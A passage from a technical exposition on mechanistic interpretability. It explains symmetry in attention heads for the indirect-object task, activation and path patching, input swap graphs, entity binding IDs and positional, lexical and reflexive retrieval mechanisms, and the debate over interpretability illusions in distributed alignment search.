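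Suppose the query comes from the second "John" in the opening example and the only candidates are the earlier "Mary" and "John". "Mary" scores 1 and "John" scores 5, so the softmax gives "John" $e^5/(e^5 + e^1)$, or 98% of the attention, which makes this a duplicate-token head. With a negative $a$, the head would attend more to a different name. The constant $b$ adds equally to both scores and cancels, so it matters only when the candidates include words other than names, such as "went".

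The same cancellation makes the constraint on scores looser than it first appears. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, prove that rotating a cloud of points leaves a head's attention weights unchanged exactly when it leaves the differences within each row of scores unchanged. The same reasoning applies to names. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 7 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

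gives the same attention among the three names as $S$, although it looks as if it treats them quite differently. A researcher who looks for symmetry in raw scores can miss it for this reason alone.

The same argument applies to what a head writes. Let the matrix entry for $u$ and $v$ now be the amount by which attending to $u$ raises the logit of $v$. If the head treats all names alike, this matrix has the same form, and attending to "Mary" adds $a + b$ to the logit of "Mary" and $b$ to that of every other name. Again, $b$ cancels in the logit difference. If $a$ is positive, the head copies names, as the name movers do. If $a$ is negative, it is a negative name mover.

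The final token of the prompt, "to", is not a name, so its attention scores with the names form a single row. If every renaming leaves that row unchanged, its entries are equal. A head that treats all names alike therefore cannot attend more strongly from "to" to "Mary" because of the name itself. Any difference has to come from position or from information that earlier heads have written. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the S-inhibition heads provide this information.

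No single head in GPT-2 small can match or copy all 100 names of the original dataset in exactly the same way. The exact form over those names, $aI + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, has rank at least 99 unless $a$ is zero. But the model splits its 768 dimensions among 12 heads, so each head computes its scores and outputs through only 64 dimensions, and its matrices have rank at most 64. A head can come close, because 100 vectors can be nearly perpendicular in 64 dimensions. The small overlaps that remain would differ from pair to pair and might contribute to oddities like the one with Lisa and Katie, though that is speculation.

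### Sum and difference parts

With only two names, the symmetric matrix does something simple to any pair of numbers $(x, y)$, one for each name. Every such pair is the sum of a part in which both names get the same number and a part in which they get opposite numbers:

$$(x, y) = \left(\tfrac{x+y}{2}, \tfrac{x+y}{2}\right) + \left(\tfrac{x-y}{2}, -\tfrac{x-y}{2}\right)$$

Exchanging the names leaves the first part, the sum part, unchanged and reverses the sign of the second, the difference part. A symmetric matrix multiplies the sum part by $a + 2b$ and the difference part by $a$, without mixing them. For example, with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the pair (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) and (1, −1). The matrix turns these into (12, 12) and (4, −4), which add up to (16, 8).

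Any model's activity can be split arithmetically into a sum part and a difference part, so finding both is not a discovery. However, a symmetric linear component cannot turn a sum part into a difference part, so it cannot create a preference between the two names from a signal that is the same for both.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models small enough to compare with this picture. Each sequence had a start marker, two different names, one of those names again and a middle marker, where the model had to output the name that appeared only once. There were six names, and every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, while one with two heads solved the task perfectly. The first head's output pointed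 mostly along the sum of the correct and incorrect names' directions. The second head's output pointed mostly along their difference but also contained some of the sum. Adhikari says the analysis is not foolproof.

The symmetric form explains why one head isn't enough. If the head treats all names alike, the final marker gives each of the three name positions an amount of attention that doesn't depend on the names. If $a$ is positive, the repeated name gets two contributions and scores higher than the correct one when the first two positions get equal attention. Putting more attention on one of those positions helps with one order of the names and hurts with the other. If $a$ is negative, the correct name can score higher than the repeated one, but not higher than the four names that aren't in the prompt.

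Two heads can avoid this if the first attends equally to the first two names with $a = 10$ and the second attends to the repeated mention with $a = -5$. The correct name then gets 5, the repeated name gets 5 − 5 = 0, and the absent names get 0. When Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged embedding, the trained heads attended in much this way, one to the first two positions and the other mainly to the repeated mention. In the example, the second head contributes (0, −5) to the correct and repeated names, which is a mixture of sum and difference, so symmetry does not require the heads to divide the sum and difference cleanly between them.

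However, the trained heads cannot be exactly symmetric, because each has four dimensions and copying six names equally well takes a matrix of rank at least five. The model is right on every relabeling, so steps 1 and 2 hold completely in this small world, but step 4 is false as an exact statement.

Another of Adhikari's experiments shows a larger departure from symmetry. A two-head model trained without position information reached about 70% accuracy. A single layer without positions cannot use the order of the names, so all its inputs are renamings of one another, and an equivariant model would get either all of them right or all of them wrong. Heads of the symmetric form would get none right, because the repeated name contributes twice, which puts the correct name's score between those of the repeated name and the absent names. The trained model must therefore favor some names, even though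 its training data was perfectly symmetric.

### What symmetric data does to learning

Theorists have mostly asked when training produces a rule that ignores the identity of symbols. In 2023 Enric Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, for a large family of relational tasks, transformers that train on enough data generalize to symbols they have never seen. Musat and colleagues study the path of training itself. Their main theorem says that if a model's weights start out symmetric, gradient descent keeps them symmetric. The proof goes roughly like this:

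1. If the weights respect the admissible relabelings, relabeling a prompt relabels the model's internal vectors and its output but leaves every attention weight and the loss unchanged.
2. The gradient on the relabeled prompt is therefore the relabeled version of the gradient on the original.
3. Both prompts are equally common in the data, so the average gradient is the same after relabeling.
4. A gradient with this property has the same restricted form as the weights, and subtracting a multiple of it preserves that form.

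The restricted form extends the one for names. Where the task depends on fixed pairs, such as a capital and its country, two tokens can be the same, partners or unrelated. The token part of the gradient accordingly has three free numbers,

$$c_1\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + c_2 I + c_3 C$$

where $C$ exchanges each token with its partner. Musat and colleagues center the embeddings so that they average to zero, which removes the first term.

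The theorem rests on six assumptions. Three concern the data: the associated pairs are interchangeable, blocks of text have random positional offsets, and rare tokens get new random embeddings in every sequence so that the model can't memorize them. The other three concern the model: token and position embeddings are orthogonal, each head's query and key matrices act as a single trainable matrix, and the matrices that carry information from one position to another are fixed and write into separate subspaces. The last assumption is a big simplification, since a real transformer trains those matrices too, and Musat and colleagues only sketch how to relax it.

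They also prove only that symmetric weights stay symmetric, and real training starts from random weights, which are not symmetric. In their experiments the weights moved towards the symmetric set during training, but they have no proof that this must happen. A single training run can still end up favoring one name, such as Lisa, even if the random starting weights favor no name on average. In that case, renaming turns one possible run into another that was equally likely, so the collection of possible runs is symmetric, but not necessarily each run.

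Models within the symmetric set can still implement different solutions. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the set has 28 dimensions, and learning concentrated on four. Three of them together make an induction head, and the fourth outputs the current token's memorized partner. Both mechanisms respect the admissible relabelings. Memorization emerged first and slowed the induction head's development by shrinking its gradient to the share of the data that memorization could not solve. In a three-layer model, an induction head can use any of three pairs of layers, and the starting weights determined which pair it used.

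### Tokens with no fixed meaning

Memorizing which tokens go together doesn't help a model when tokens change meaning between sequences. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", each giving the product of two elements of a small group. They randomly assigned the 16 letter tokens to group elements for every new sequence, so "k" might be a rotation in one sequence and a reflection in the next. The model therefore had to work out each token's role from the facts in that sequence.

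The model reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on questions where neither the fact nor its reversed form ("bk" for "kb") had appeared earlier. It was also nearly perfect on eight-element groups that were not in its training data. When a model learns addition with fixed number tokens, its embeddings can store useful facts about each number, but this model's embeddings had no such facts to store.

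One head does most of the copying. When Todd and colleagues patched its activation from a sequence that contained the answer into one that did not, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The head attends to the answer of an earlier identical fact and raises the logit of that token. If there is no identical fact, it uses the reversed one, whose answer is correct in groups where order doesn't matter but can be wrong in others. The head promotes the token it attends to more than 97% of the time, whether or not that token is correct.

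This is how a head with a large positive $a$ would behave. But the 97% figure reflects only which token ranked highest, so $a$ could still vary among the 16 letters. The relabeling symmetry also doesn't determine how the model finds an answer it cannot copy. Todd and colleagues found evidence that the model recognizes identity elements and eliminates impossible answers, and both methods are consistent with the symmetry because they treat the letters alike.

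### Heads that trade places

A layer can be symmetric even if none of its heads is. Suppose a task uses two names and the layer has two heads, one that attends only to "Mary" and copies it and one that does the same for "John". Swapping the names swaps the two heads' roles, and their summed output changes exactly as the symmetry requires. A researcher who examined only one head would find a detector for a particular name and might wrongly conclude that the model does not respect the symmetry.

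The idea comes from work on vision. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, looked at InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found families of neurons that detect the same feature in different orientations. One family has ten curve detectors. If someone rotates the image, a different member responds. The connections follow the same pattern, since the weight from one neuron to another is roughly the weight between their rotated counterparts:

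$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

The same condition, applied to names instead of neurons, led to $aI + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The families were not always complete, and Olah and colleagues note that a network can be equivariant in many ways without having transformed copies of its neurons.

For a single layer of attention, Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, work out all the possibilities. Let $M_h$ be the query-key matrix of head $h$, which determines its scores, and let $R_h$ be the matrix that determines what it writes. If the heads all have different query-key matrices and each writes something, the layer is equivariant exactly when, for every renaming with permutation matrix $P$ and every head $h$, there is a head $h'$ such that

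$$M_{h'} = P M_h P^\top \quad\text{and}\quad R_{h'} = P R_h P^\top$$

If $h'$ is always $h$ itself, every head is symmetric, as in step 4. Otherwise, renaming permutes the heads. If heads share one query-key matrix, only the sum of what they write has to satisfy the condition. The theorem also covers other symmetries, with $P$ replaced by the matrices that represent them.

Ông and Bökman's experiment with addition modulo 24, where 0 follows 23 as on a clock, shows symmetries permuting attention heads. The model received three numbers and had to output the sum of each pair. Adding the same amount to all three inputs adds twice that amount to every output, so the task has 24 shifts as symmetries. In a trained layer with 32 heads, they found 12 query-key matrices arranged in a ring, and each shift moved every matrix to another place in the ring or left it in place. Since there are 24 shifts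 and only 12 places, a shift by 12 leaves all the matrices where they were.

Ông and Bökman got this result by adding a penalty for departures from equivariance. When they trained the model on the task alone, it solved the task without becoming equivariant. They point out that the inputs are one-hot vectors, so solving the task does not force the layer to be equivariant on all the other vectors it could receive. A version trained on addition modulo 15 became very nearly equivariant but got 0% on test examples, despite 100% on its training data. In that run, the symmetric structure must have come from the penalty rather than from a general solution to the task.

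A second experiment used no penalty. The model had to read a field of arrows from an image, and four of the six heads in its last layer ended up trading places under rotations and reflections. The other two were each symmetric. This is better evidence that the structure can arise from the task, although all the earlier layers were equivariant by design, so the last layer's input already respected the symmetry.

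The theorem can be applied to first names. By a standard result about permutations, heads that differ from one another and trade places under every renaming of 100 names must number at least 100. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12. If such a layer were exactly equivariant, each head that contributes anything would need a score matrix of the form $aI + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and with 64 dimensions per head, $a$ would have to be zero. No head could then detect a repeated name by comparing names. GPT-2 small does detect repeated names, so its attention layers can be only approximately symmetric, and the theorem does not cover approximate symmetry.

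It does not cover several layers together either. A later layer can undo an asymmetry that an earlier one introduces, as in the rotating coordinate systems that Lutz and colleagues describe. Ông and Bökman also cite earlier work showing that ordinary networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, can be equivariant even when their individual layers are not. So the inference from a network's symmetry to the symmetry of its parts is strongest for one layer of attention with an exact symmetry, and a pretrained language model is very different from that case.

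### Forcing the symmetry at every layer

One way around the problem is to train a second model in which asymmetric layers do badly. Lutz and colleagues did this for in-context classification. Each prompt contained 64 points, each with seven coordinates and one of three class labels, followed by a new point to classify. In the main experiments, the models had up to five layers, with one attention head each and no MLPs. In the second model, every layer shuffled the seven feature coordinates and the three label coordinates at random, applied attention, and then undid the shuffle before adding the result back. The weights could easily compensate for a fixed shuffle, but this one changes on every pass, so a layer does well only if it treats the coordinates alike.

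The weights of the ordinary model had little visible structure, but those of the symmetrized model were easy to read. Each layer has two 10 × 10 matrices, one for attention and one for what the head writes. Symmetry alone reduces each matrix from 100 numbers to six: two for features, two for labels and one for each direction between them. Training made three of these nearly zero, leaving a multiple of the identity for the features and a matrix $\gamma(I + \delta\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top)$ for the labels, with $\delta$ close to −1/3. At $\delta = -1/3$, the label matrix turns (1, 0, 0) into $\gamma$(2/3, −1/3, −1/3), keeping only the differences between the three classes.

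Fixing $\delta$ at −1/3 leaves two numbers per matrix and gives an update rule for the whole layer. Let $X$ hold the features of the labeled points, $Y$ their labels and $Y^c$ the labels after the common part has gone. Then

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha XX^\top + \gamma Y^c (Y^c)^\top\right)$$
$$X \leftarrow X + \alpha' A X, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y + \gamma' A Y^c$$

Each point attends to others with similar features and the same label, then moves towards a weighted average of them. Over several layers, the classes separate. The new point starts without a label, so at first it can attend only to points with similar features, and it gradually takes on their label.

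If points move towards their neighbors, as the rule implies, adding unlabeled points should improve accuracy, because they show where the clusters are. With eight labeled points per prompt, a transformer's accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as Lutz and colleagues added unlabeled ones. When they replaced the unlabeled points with random noise, the transformer no longer beat a standard classifier that used only the labeled points.

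The evidence that the original model follows the same rule is how closely the two models agree. Lutz and colleagues compared the probabilities the two models gave to the correct class on 10,000 tasks and found an $R^2$ above 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They first averaged each kind of model over five training runs to smooth out differences between individual models. The readable rule agrees less closely with the original, with an $R^2$ of about 0.96 when it uses three numbers per matrix and about 0.9 when it uses two.

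They also compared how the outputs respond to small changes in the new point and in the labeled examples. These responses were about as similar between the two kinds of model as between two ordinary training runs. Lutz and colleagues conclude from all this that symmetrizing changes how the model represents the algorithm, not the algorithm itself. But these responses are derivatives of the function from prompts to answers, and two models that compute the same function have the same derivatives, even if they compute it differently. The comparison tests more sensitively whether the functions match, but adds little evidence about the layers in between.

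The tidy form of the symmetrized model's weights doesn't help close this gap either, because the random shuffling strongly favored that form from the start. A more direct test would be to look for a change of coordinates at each layer of the original model that turns its activations into those of the symmetrized model. If the same changes of coordinates worked on new prompts, and patching activations from one model into the other preserved the answers, we would have much better reason to think that the original model had been following the readable rule all along.

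## Swapping inputs to find what one component carries

One way to find out what a component passes on is to give it a different prompt from the rest of the model, which is what activation patching does. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, and let $M(x;\, C \leftarrow x')$ be its output on $x$ when component $C$ has the activation it would have on another prompt $x'$. If

$$M(x;\, C \leftarrow x') = M(x)$$

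then $C$ does not pass on what differs between the two prompts, at least as far as the output shows. If the output changes, $C$ passes on at least part of the difference.

A component can hold information that a swap doesn't reveal, because later steps may discard it. Suppose one part of a program stores the sum of two numbers, and the program prints only whether the sum is odd or even. Replacing a stored 4 with a 6 doesn't change the output, even though that part holds the whole sum. A swap therefore tests only which differences in a component's activation affect the model's output.

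### Two signals in the S-inhibition heads

The S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. They could do this with the token signal ("avoid John"), the position signal ("avoid the second slot"), or both. The model's answers alone don't show which. To separate the two signals, we can run the model on the original prompt but give only the S-inhibition heads one of the other three prompts from the earlier table. The order swap inverts only the position signal, renaming inverts only the token signal, and the subject swap inverts both.

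Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on all four S-inhibition heads at once and let the later layers recompute. They also used prompts in which random names replaced the original ones, so the token signal referred to someone who wasn't in the sentence. The table compares their results with the logit difference each hypothesis predicts. The predictions assume that the name movers get their whole preference from these heads, so inverting the only signal reverses the preference and removing it leaves none.

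| Prompt given to the S-inhibition heads | Token signal only | Position signal only | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Order swap | 3.55 | −3.55 | −0.99 |
| Renaming | −3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Subject swap | −3.55 | −3.55 | −3.16 |
| Random names | 0 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| Random names and order swap | 0 | −3.55 | −1.96 |

The heads send both the token signal and the position signal. The order swap gave the wrong name the higher logit, but it would have had no effect if the heads sent only the token signal. Renaming halved the logit difference, so the heads can't be sending only the position signal, which renaming leaves unchanged. When the two signals conflict, the position signal has the stronger effect.

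Wang and colleagues fitted a simple sum to the six results. Let $s_{pos}$ be 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted, and define $s_{tok}$ the same way, with 0 for random names. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{pos} + 0.99\, s_{tok}$$

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The two signals hardly interact. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the token signal is right and by 4.93 when it is inverted. All six measured values are a little higher than the formula gives, by 0.14 to 0.45, so adding a constant of about 0.3 would improve the fit. That constant may come from other components, which still receive the original prompt.

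The meaning of "position" is less clear here. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", the second slot is two tokens closer to the repeated "John" than the first slot. The order swap therefore changes both the slot of the repeated name and the distance between its two occurrences. Wang and colleagues ruled out a third possibility, that the heads send the name's absolute position in the text. When they patched from prompts with longer openings, which moved every name but kept the distance the same, the logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before. They expect most of the signal to be about distance. One could test this by adding words between the two clauses, which would change the distance but not the slot.

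### What a chosen swap leaves out

A swap can't reveal a component whose activation it doesn't change, however important that component is. The duplicate-token and induction heads, which supply information to the S-inhibition heads, are an example. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads' output from prompts with an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they patched from prompts with different names in the same slots, the drop was less than 8% as large. A researcher who changed only the names would have concluded that these heads play almost no role in the task.

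Altering the positions shows that the heads matter, so the small effect of altering the names means that these heads pass on where the repeated name was and very little about which name it is. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the token signal by another route. They attend to the second "John", so they could read the name there directly.

Backup heads can also hide an effect. The swap changes the component's activation, but other heads compensate and the output stays nearly the same. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, backup name movers hid most of the effect. Of the eight backup heads they listed, four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first mention of the subject, and one attended to the second mention and lowered the subject's score. One of the negative name movers also began to favor the right answer. The list of eight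 was partly arbitrary, since they left out heads that already belonged to another group and any with an effect below 2%.

Path patching helps with this problem by holding the other heads at their original activations, so that they can't react, and measuring only what the patched head adds to the logits directly. But this removes every effect that runs through those heads, including effects that normally contribute to the model's output. If an S-inhibition head worked only by redirecting the name movers, path patching of this kind would show no effect. To rule out a role for a component, the experimenter therefore needs to measure its effect both with the other heads held fixed and with them free to react.

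### Trying every swap

The experiments on the S-inhibition heads started from a guess about what those heads might send. An *input swap graph* needs no such guess about the component, although it still depends on which prompts are in the dataset. It works like this:

1. Choose one component, such as the output of a name mover at the final token, and a set of about 100 prompts.
2. For every ordered pair of prompts $(x, x')$, run the model on $x$ with the component's activation from $x'$.
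3. Measure how far the swap moves the model's probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical.
4. Draw a graph with the prompts as nodes, and connect two prompts more strongly the less their swap changed the output.
5. Use a standard clustering algorithm to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of prompts with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the outside.
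6. Look for a property that the prompts in each community share and that differs between communities, such as the right answer or the order of the names.

If the component carries some variable, all prompts with the same value of that variable are interchangeable as its input, so each community should correspond to one value. The property in step 6 is a candidate for that variable.

This reading can be wrong, as in the program that prints only "odd" or "even", where the graph would have two communities although the component stores many different sums. A swap between two inputs can also preserve the output in one direction but not the other. If a program multiplies $a$ by $b$ and a component stores $b$, then on an input with $a = 0$ any value of $b$ gives the same result, but putting that input's $b$ into a run on another input may change the result. Both problems are less likely when the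 output is detailed, which is a reason to compare whole probability distributions instead of logit differences.

The number of swaps grows with the square of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts there are 9,900 swaps for each component, and covering all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the final token takes more than 1.4 million forward passes. This growth also limits how varied the prompts can be. With 100 different names among 100 prompts, most communities would have only one or two members, so the experiments on the indirect object task mostly used five names.

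For one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, the communities match the right answer almost perfectly, as we would expect from a head that copies the right name into the output. The exceptions are some of the prompts in which the object is a bone. These lie close together in the graph even when their answers differ, perhaps because the model predicts that a dog will receive the bone and relies less on the names. Other prompts with a bone lie elsewhere in the graph, so this can't be the whole explanation.

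Patching only the head's query instead of its output gives two communities, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. The S-inhibition heads show the same division, and each half contains smaller groups for the repeated name. So the graph recovers both signals and their ranking without the need to design a separate dataset for each.

It also showed, unexpectedly, that one of the weaker backup name movers sorts prompts by the gender of the repeated name. Gender doesn't help find the answer in these templates, and it is unclear what the model does with it. The four standard prompts could have shown this only if the two names happened to differ in gender, and even then gender would have been confounded with identity. For other heads, the graph has no visible structure.

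In three larger models, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, the communities match known properties of the prompts less closely. A stronger test is whether the communities predict an intervention's effect. If certain components carry the order of the names, the repeated name or its gender, giving them prompts with the opposite values should make the model choose the wrong name. In GPT-2 small, this changed the logit difference from 3.8 to −2.9. Three of the four models preferred the wrong name after swaps to fewer than 3% of their components, though none of the larger ones showed a full reversal. Giving the same components random prompts had less effect, so the result doesn't come just from damage to the model.

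### Binding people to places

The only relation between the two names in the indirect object task is that one of them occurs twice. Other prompts state several facts, and the model has to track which belongs to whom. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts that place two people in the capitals of two countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask where one of them lives. They call the people entities and the countries attributes. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta.

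They proposed that the model marks the members of each pair with a shared label, called a binding ID. The activations at "Alice" and "France" would each contain the name and label 0, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" would each contain the name and label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country with Bob's label.

The activations at "France" might instead record that Alice lives there. Swapping activations distinguishes the two possibilities. Suppose another prompt begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy", and we replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", keeping the activations at all other tokens fixed. If the activations at "Italy" record that Carol lives there, the model should have trouble answering where Alice lives. If they contain only Italy and label 0, it should answer that Alice lives in Rome.

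Feng and Steinhardt found the property that the binding account predicts, which they call factorizability. When they swapped the first country, the model answered questions about the first person with the new country, and its answers about the second person did not change. Swapping people worked the same way. When they swapped both members of the first pair, the model answered correctly about the new person and had almost no preference among the countries when asked about the original person.

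Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model uses position in the text to match people with countries. LLaMA adds position information inside each attention layer instead of once at the start, so an experimenter can change the apparent position of a stored activation without altering its content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two people until the two had swapped places, and then did the same for the countries. The answers barely changed, although they should have switched if the model matched by position. Countries with later apparent positions became somewhat more likely whichever person the question was about, which they treat as a general bias towards recent tokens.

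The experiment shows "position independence" only in the sense that, once the activations contain the labels, the model doesn't need the tokens to stay where they were. The labels themselves may well reflect the order in which the pairs appeared, because the model still gives the first pair one label and the second pair another.

A third experiment exchanged the labels and left the people and countries alone. If an activation is the sum of a vector for its content and a vector for its label, then for attribute $a$ with label $k$

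$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

and subtracting activations with label 0 from activations with label 1, averaged over many prompts, leaves the difference $b(1) - b(0)$. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their labels. Feng and Steinhardt did this for the countries, for the people and for both. They corrected the scores for the model's general preference for some answers, and counted how often it still gave the answers that the original text supports:

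| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy was near zero because the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the intervention had simply destroyed the labels, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. Exchanging the labels on both the names and the cities restored the correct matches. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

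The labels also seem to carry over between tasks. With three pairs, label vectors from prompts that list all the people before the countries gave an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for vectors from the original prompts. Vectors from a task about colored shapes gave 0.71. Without usable label vectors, accuracy was about 0.3, close to the one third expected from guessing.

Feng and Steinhardt also report a task where a model doesn't use this mechanism. The prompts gave two answer options before a movie review, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and the model had to classify the review by giving a letter. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this, so they used Tulu-13B, a model further trained to follow instructions. They then exchanged the letters in a second prompt and copied over only its activations for the end of each line, "ative" and the space after it. These tokens are identical in both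 prompts and, on the binding account, would have the same content and the same label, so the swap should have had no effect. Instead, it almost completely changed which letter the model matched with which option, so the activations at the end of each line must already contain the letter. Here the model uses the kind of direct record that the experiment with countries ruled out.

### Where position stops being enough

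Two pairs are also very few. Earlier work had suggested that models find a fact by its group's position in a list, such as "the second one". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this on lists of up to 20 groups. Its "positional mechanism" uses the group's place in the list rather than the positions of its tokens, so it does not conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's result about moving tokens.

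They compared it with two other mechanisms. A *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question. To find out what Ann loves, the model looks for the group that contains Ann. A *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step in the model has found. This is useful because attention runs only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. If the question is who loves tea, the model can't find "Tim" by looking for a name with tea stored beside it, but it can follow a pointer to "Tim".

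A single pair of prompts can separate all three. The original reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last token of the original with the one from the other prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The possible results are:

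- "jam" if the patch carries the number of the group, because the second prompt asks about its second group and Joe loves jam is the second group in the original;
- "ale" if it carries the name Ann, because Ann loves ale in the original;
- "pie" if it carries a pointer to the answer, because the answer to the second prompt is pie;
- "tea" if it carries none of these.

This is a better design than one in which several hypotheses predict the same answer, as they do after a subject swap.

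In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the positional mechanism was dominant for the first and last groups in a list of 20, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the one the positional mechanism predicted, so the model probably still represented position, but imprecisely. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for more of the answers in the middle. Of these two, the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group, as expected given that attention only runs backwards, and the lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last.

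The reflexive result needed a further check, because a pointer to "pie" and the finished answer "pie" would both make the model output "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the original prompt. A finished answer would still make the model output "cod", but a pointer would have nothing in the original prompt to point to. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next layer. This supports the pointer account and shows that the model can output answers that are missing from the prompt.

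They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula. If the patch carries group number $i_P$, a name that belongs to group $i_L$ and a pointer to group $i_R$, the score of the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{lex}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve around the predicted group, whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$ and is greatest in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds weight to a single group, by an amount that depends on the group's place in the list. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the patched model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A purely positional rule that put all the probability on one group scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every group the same probability. But the contributions don't simply add up as the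 formula assumes, because the lexical one was stronger when it pointed to a group near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the broad pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine models and all ten tasks on two of them. When they put a lot of filler text between the groups, the positional signal became even more blurred in the first half of the list, and the lexical mechanism weakened. They suggest this may be one reason models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

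These results affect how far we can generalize from the S-inhibition heads. The indirect object task has only two name slots, the first and the last, so it has no middle slot where the position signal could fail. GPT-2 small is much older than these models and may work differently. But its strong reliance on the position signal could partly result from the short list of names, and no swap within Wang and colleagues' prompts would show this.

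### Patching along a single direction

A component can carry several variables at once, in different directions of its activation space. To isolate one of them, researchers can replace an activation along a single direction and leave the rest as it was. If $h$ is the activation on the prompt being run, $h'$ the activation on the other prompt and $v$ a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

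$$h_{patched} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction $v$ so that the patch changes the model's answers in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that DAS can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model does not normally use it for the task.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output through three hidden units. The hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. In normal use, only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but is multiplied by 0, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

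Suppose we now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two units that do nothing. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch works perfectly without changing the third unit. It uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

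Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the indirect object task. They tested the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, for which Wang and colleagues had found no significant role. The position signal passes this MLP because the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. They used DAS to find a direction in the MLP, patched along it between prompts that differed by an order swap, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. A result of 0% means no change, and anything above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

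Replacing the MLP's entire activation gave −8%, a slight change in favor of the right answer. Patching the single direction gave 46.7%. Most of that direction lay in the part of the space that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, and patching only along the remaining part reduced the effect to 13.5%. The dormant pathway explains the odd result that replacing one direction does so much more than replacing the whole activation.

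By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer removed 140.7% of the logit difference, and still 127.5% without the corresponding null part. Replacing the whole residual stream at the final token removed 123.6%. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' order-swap patch of the S-inhibition heads took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, a drop of 128%. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as a faithful representation of the position signal, so they don't object to patching directions in general.

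Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion" and to the test for it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the one the network uses. That unit's direction also has a part that cannot affect the output. They calculate that, with this part removed, a patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction too.

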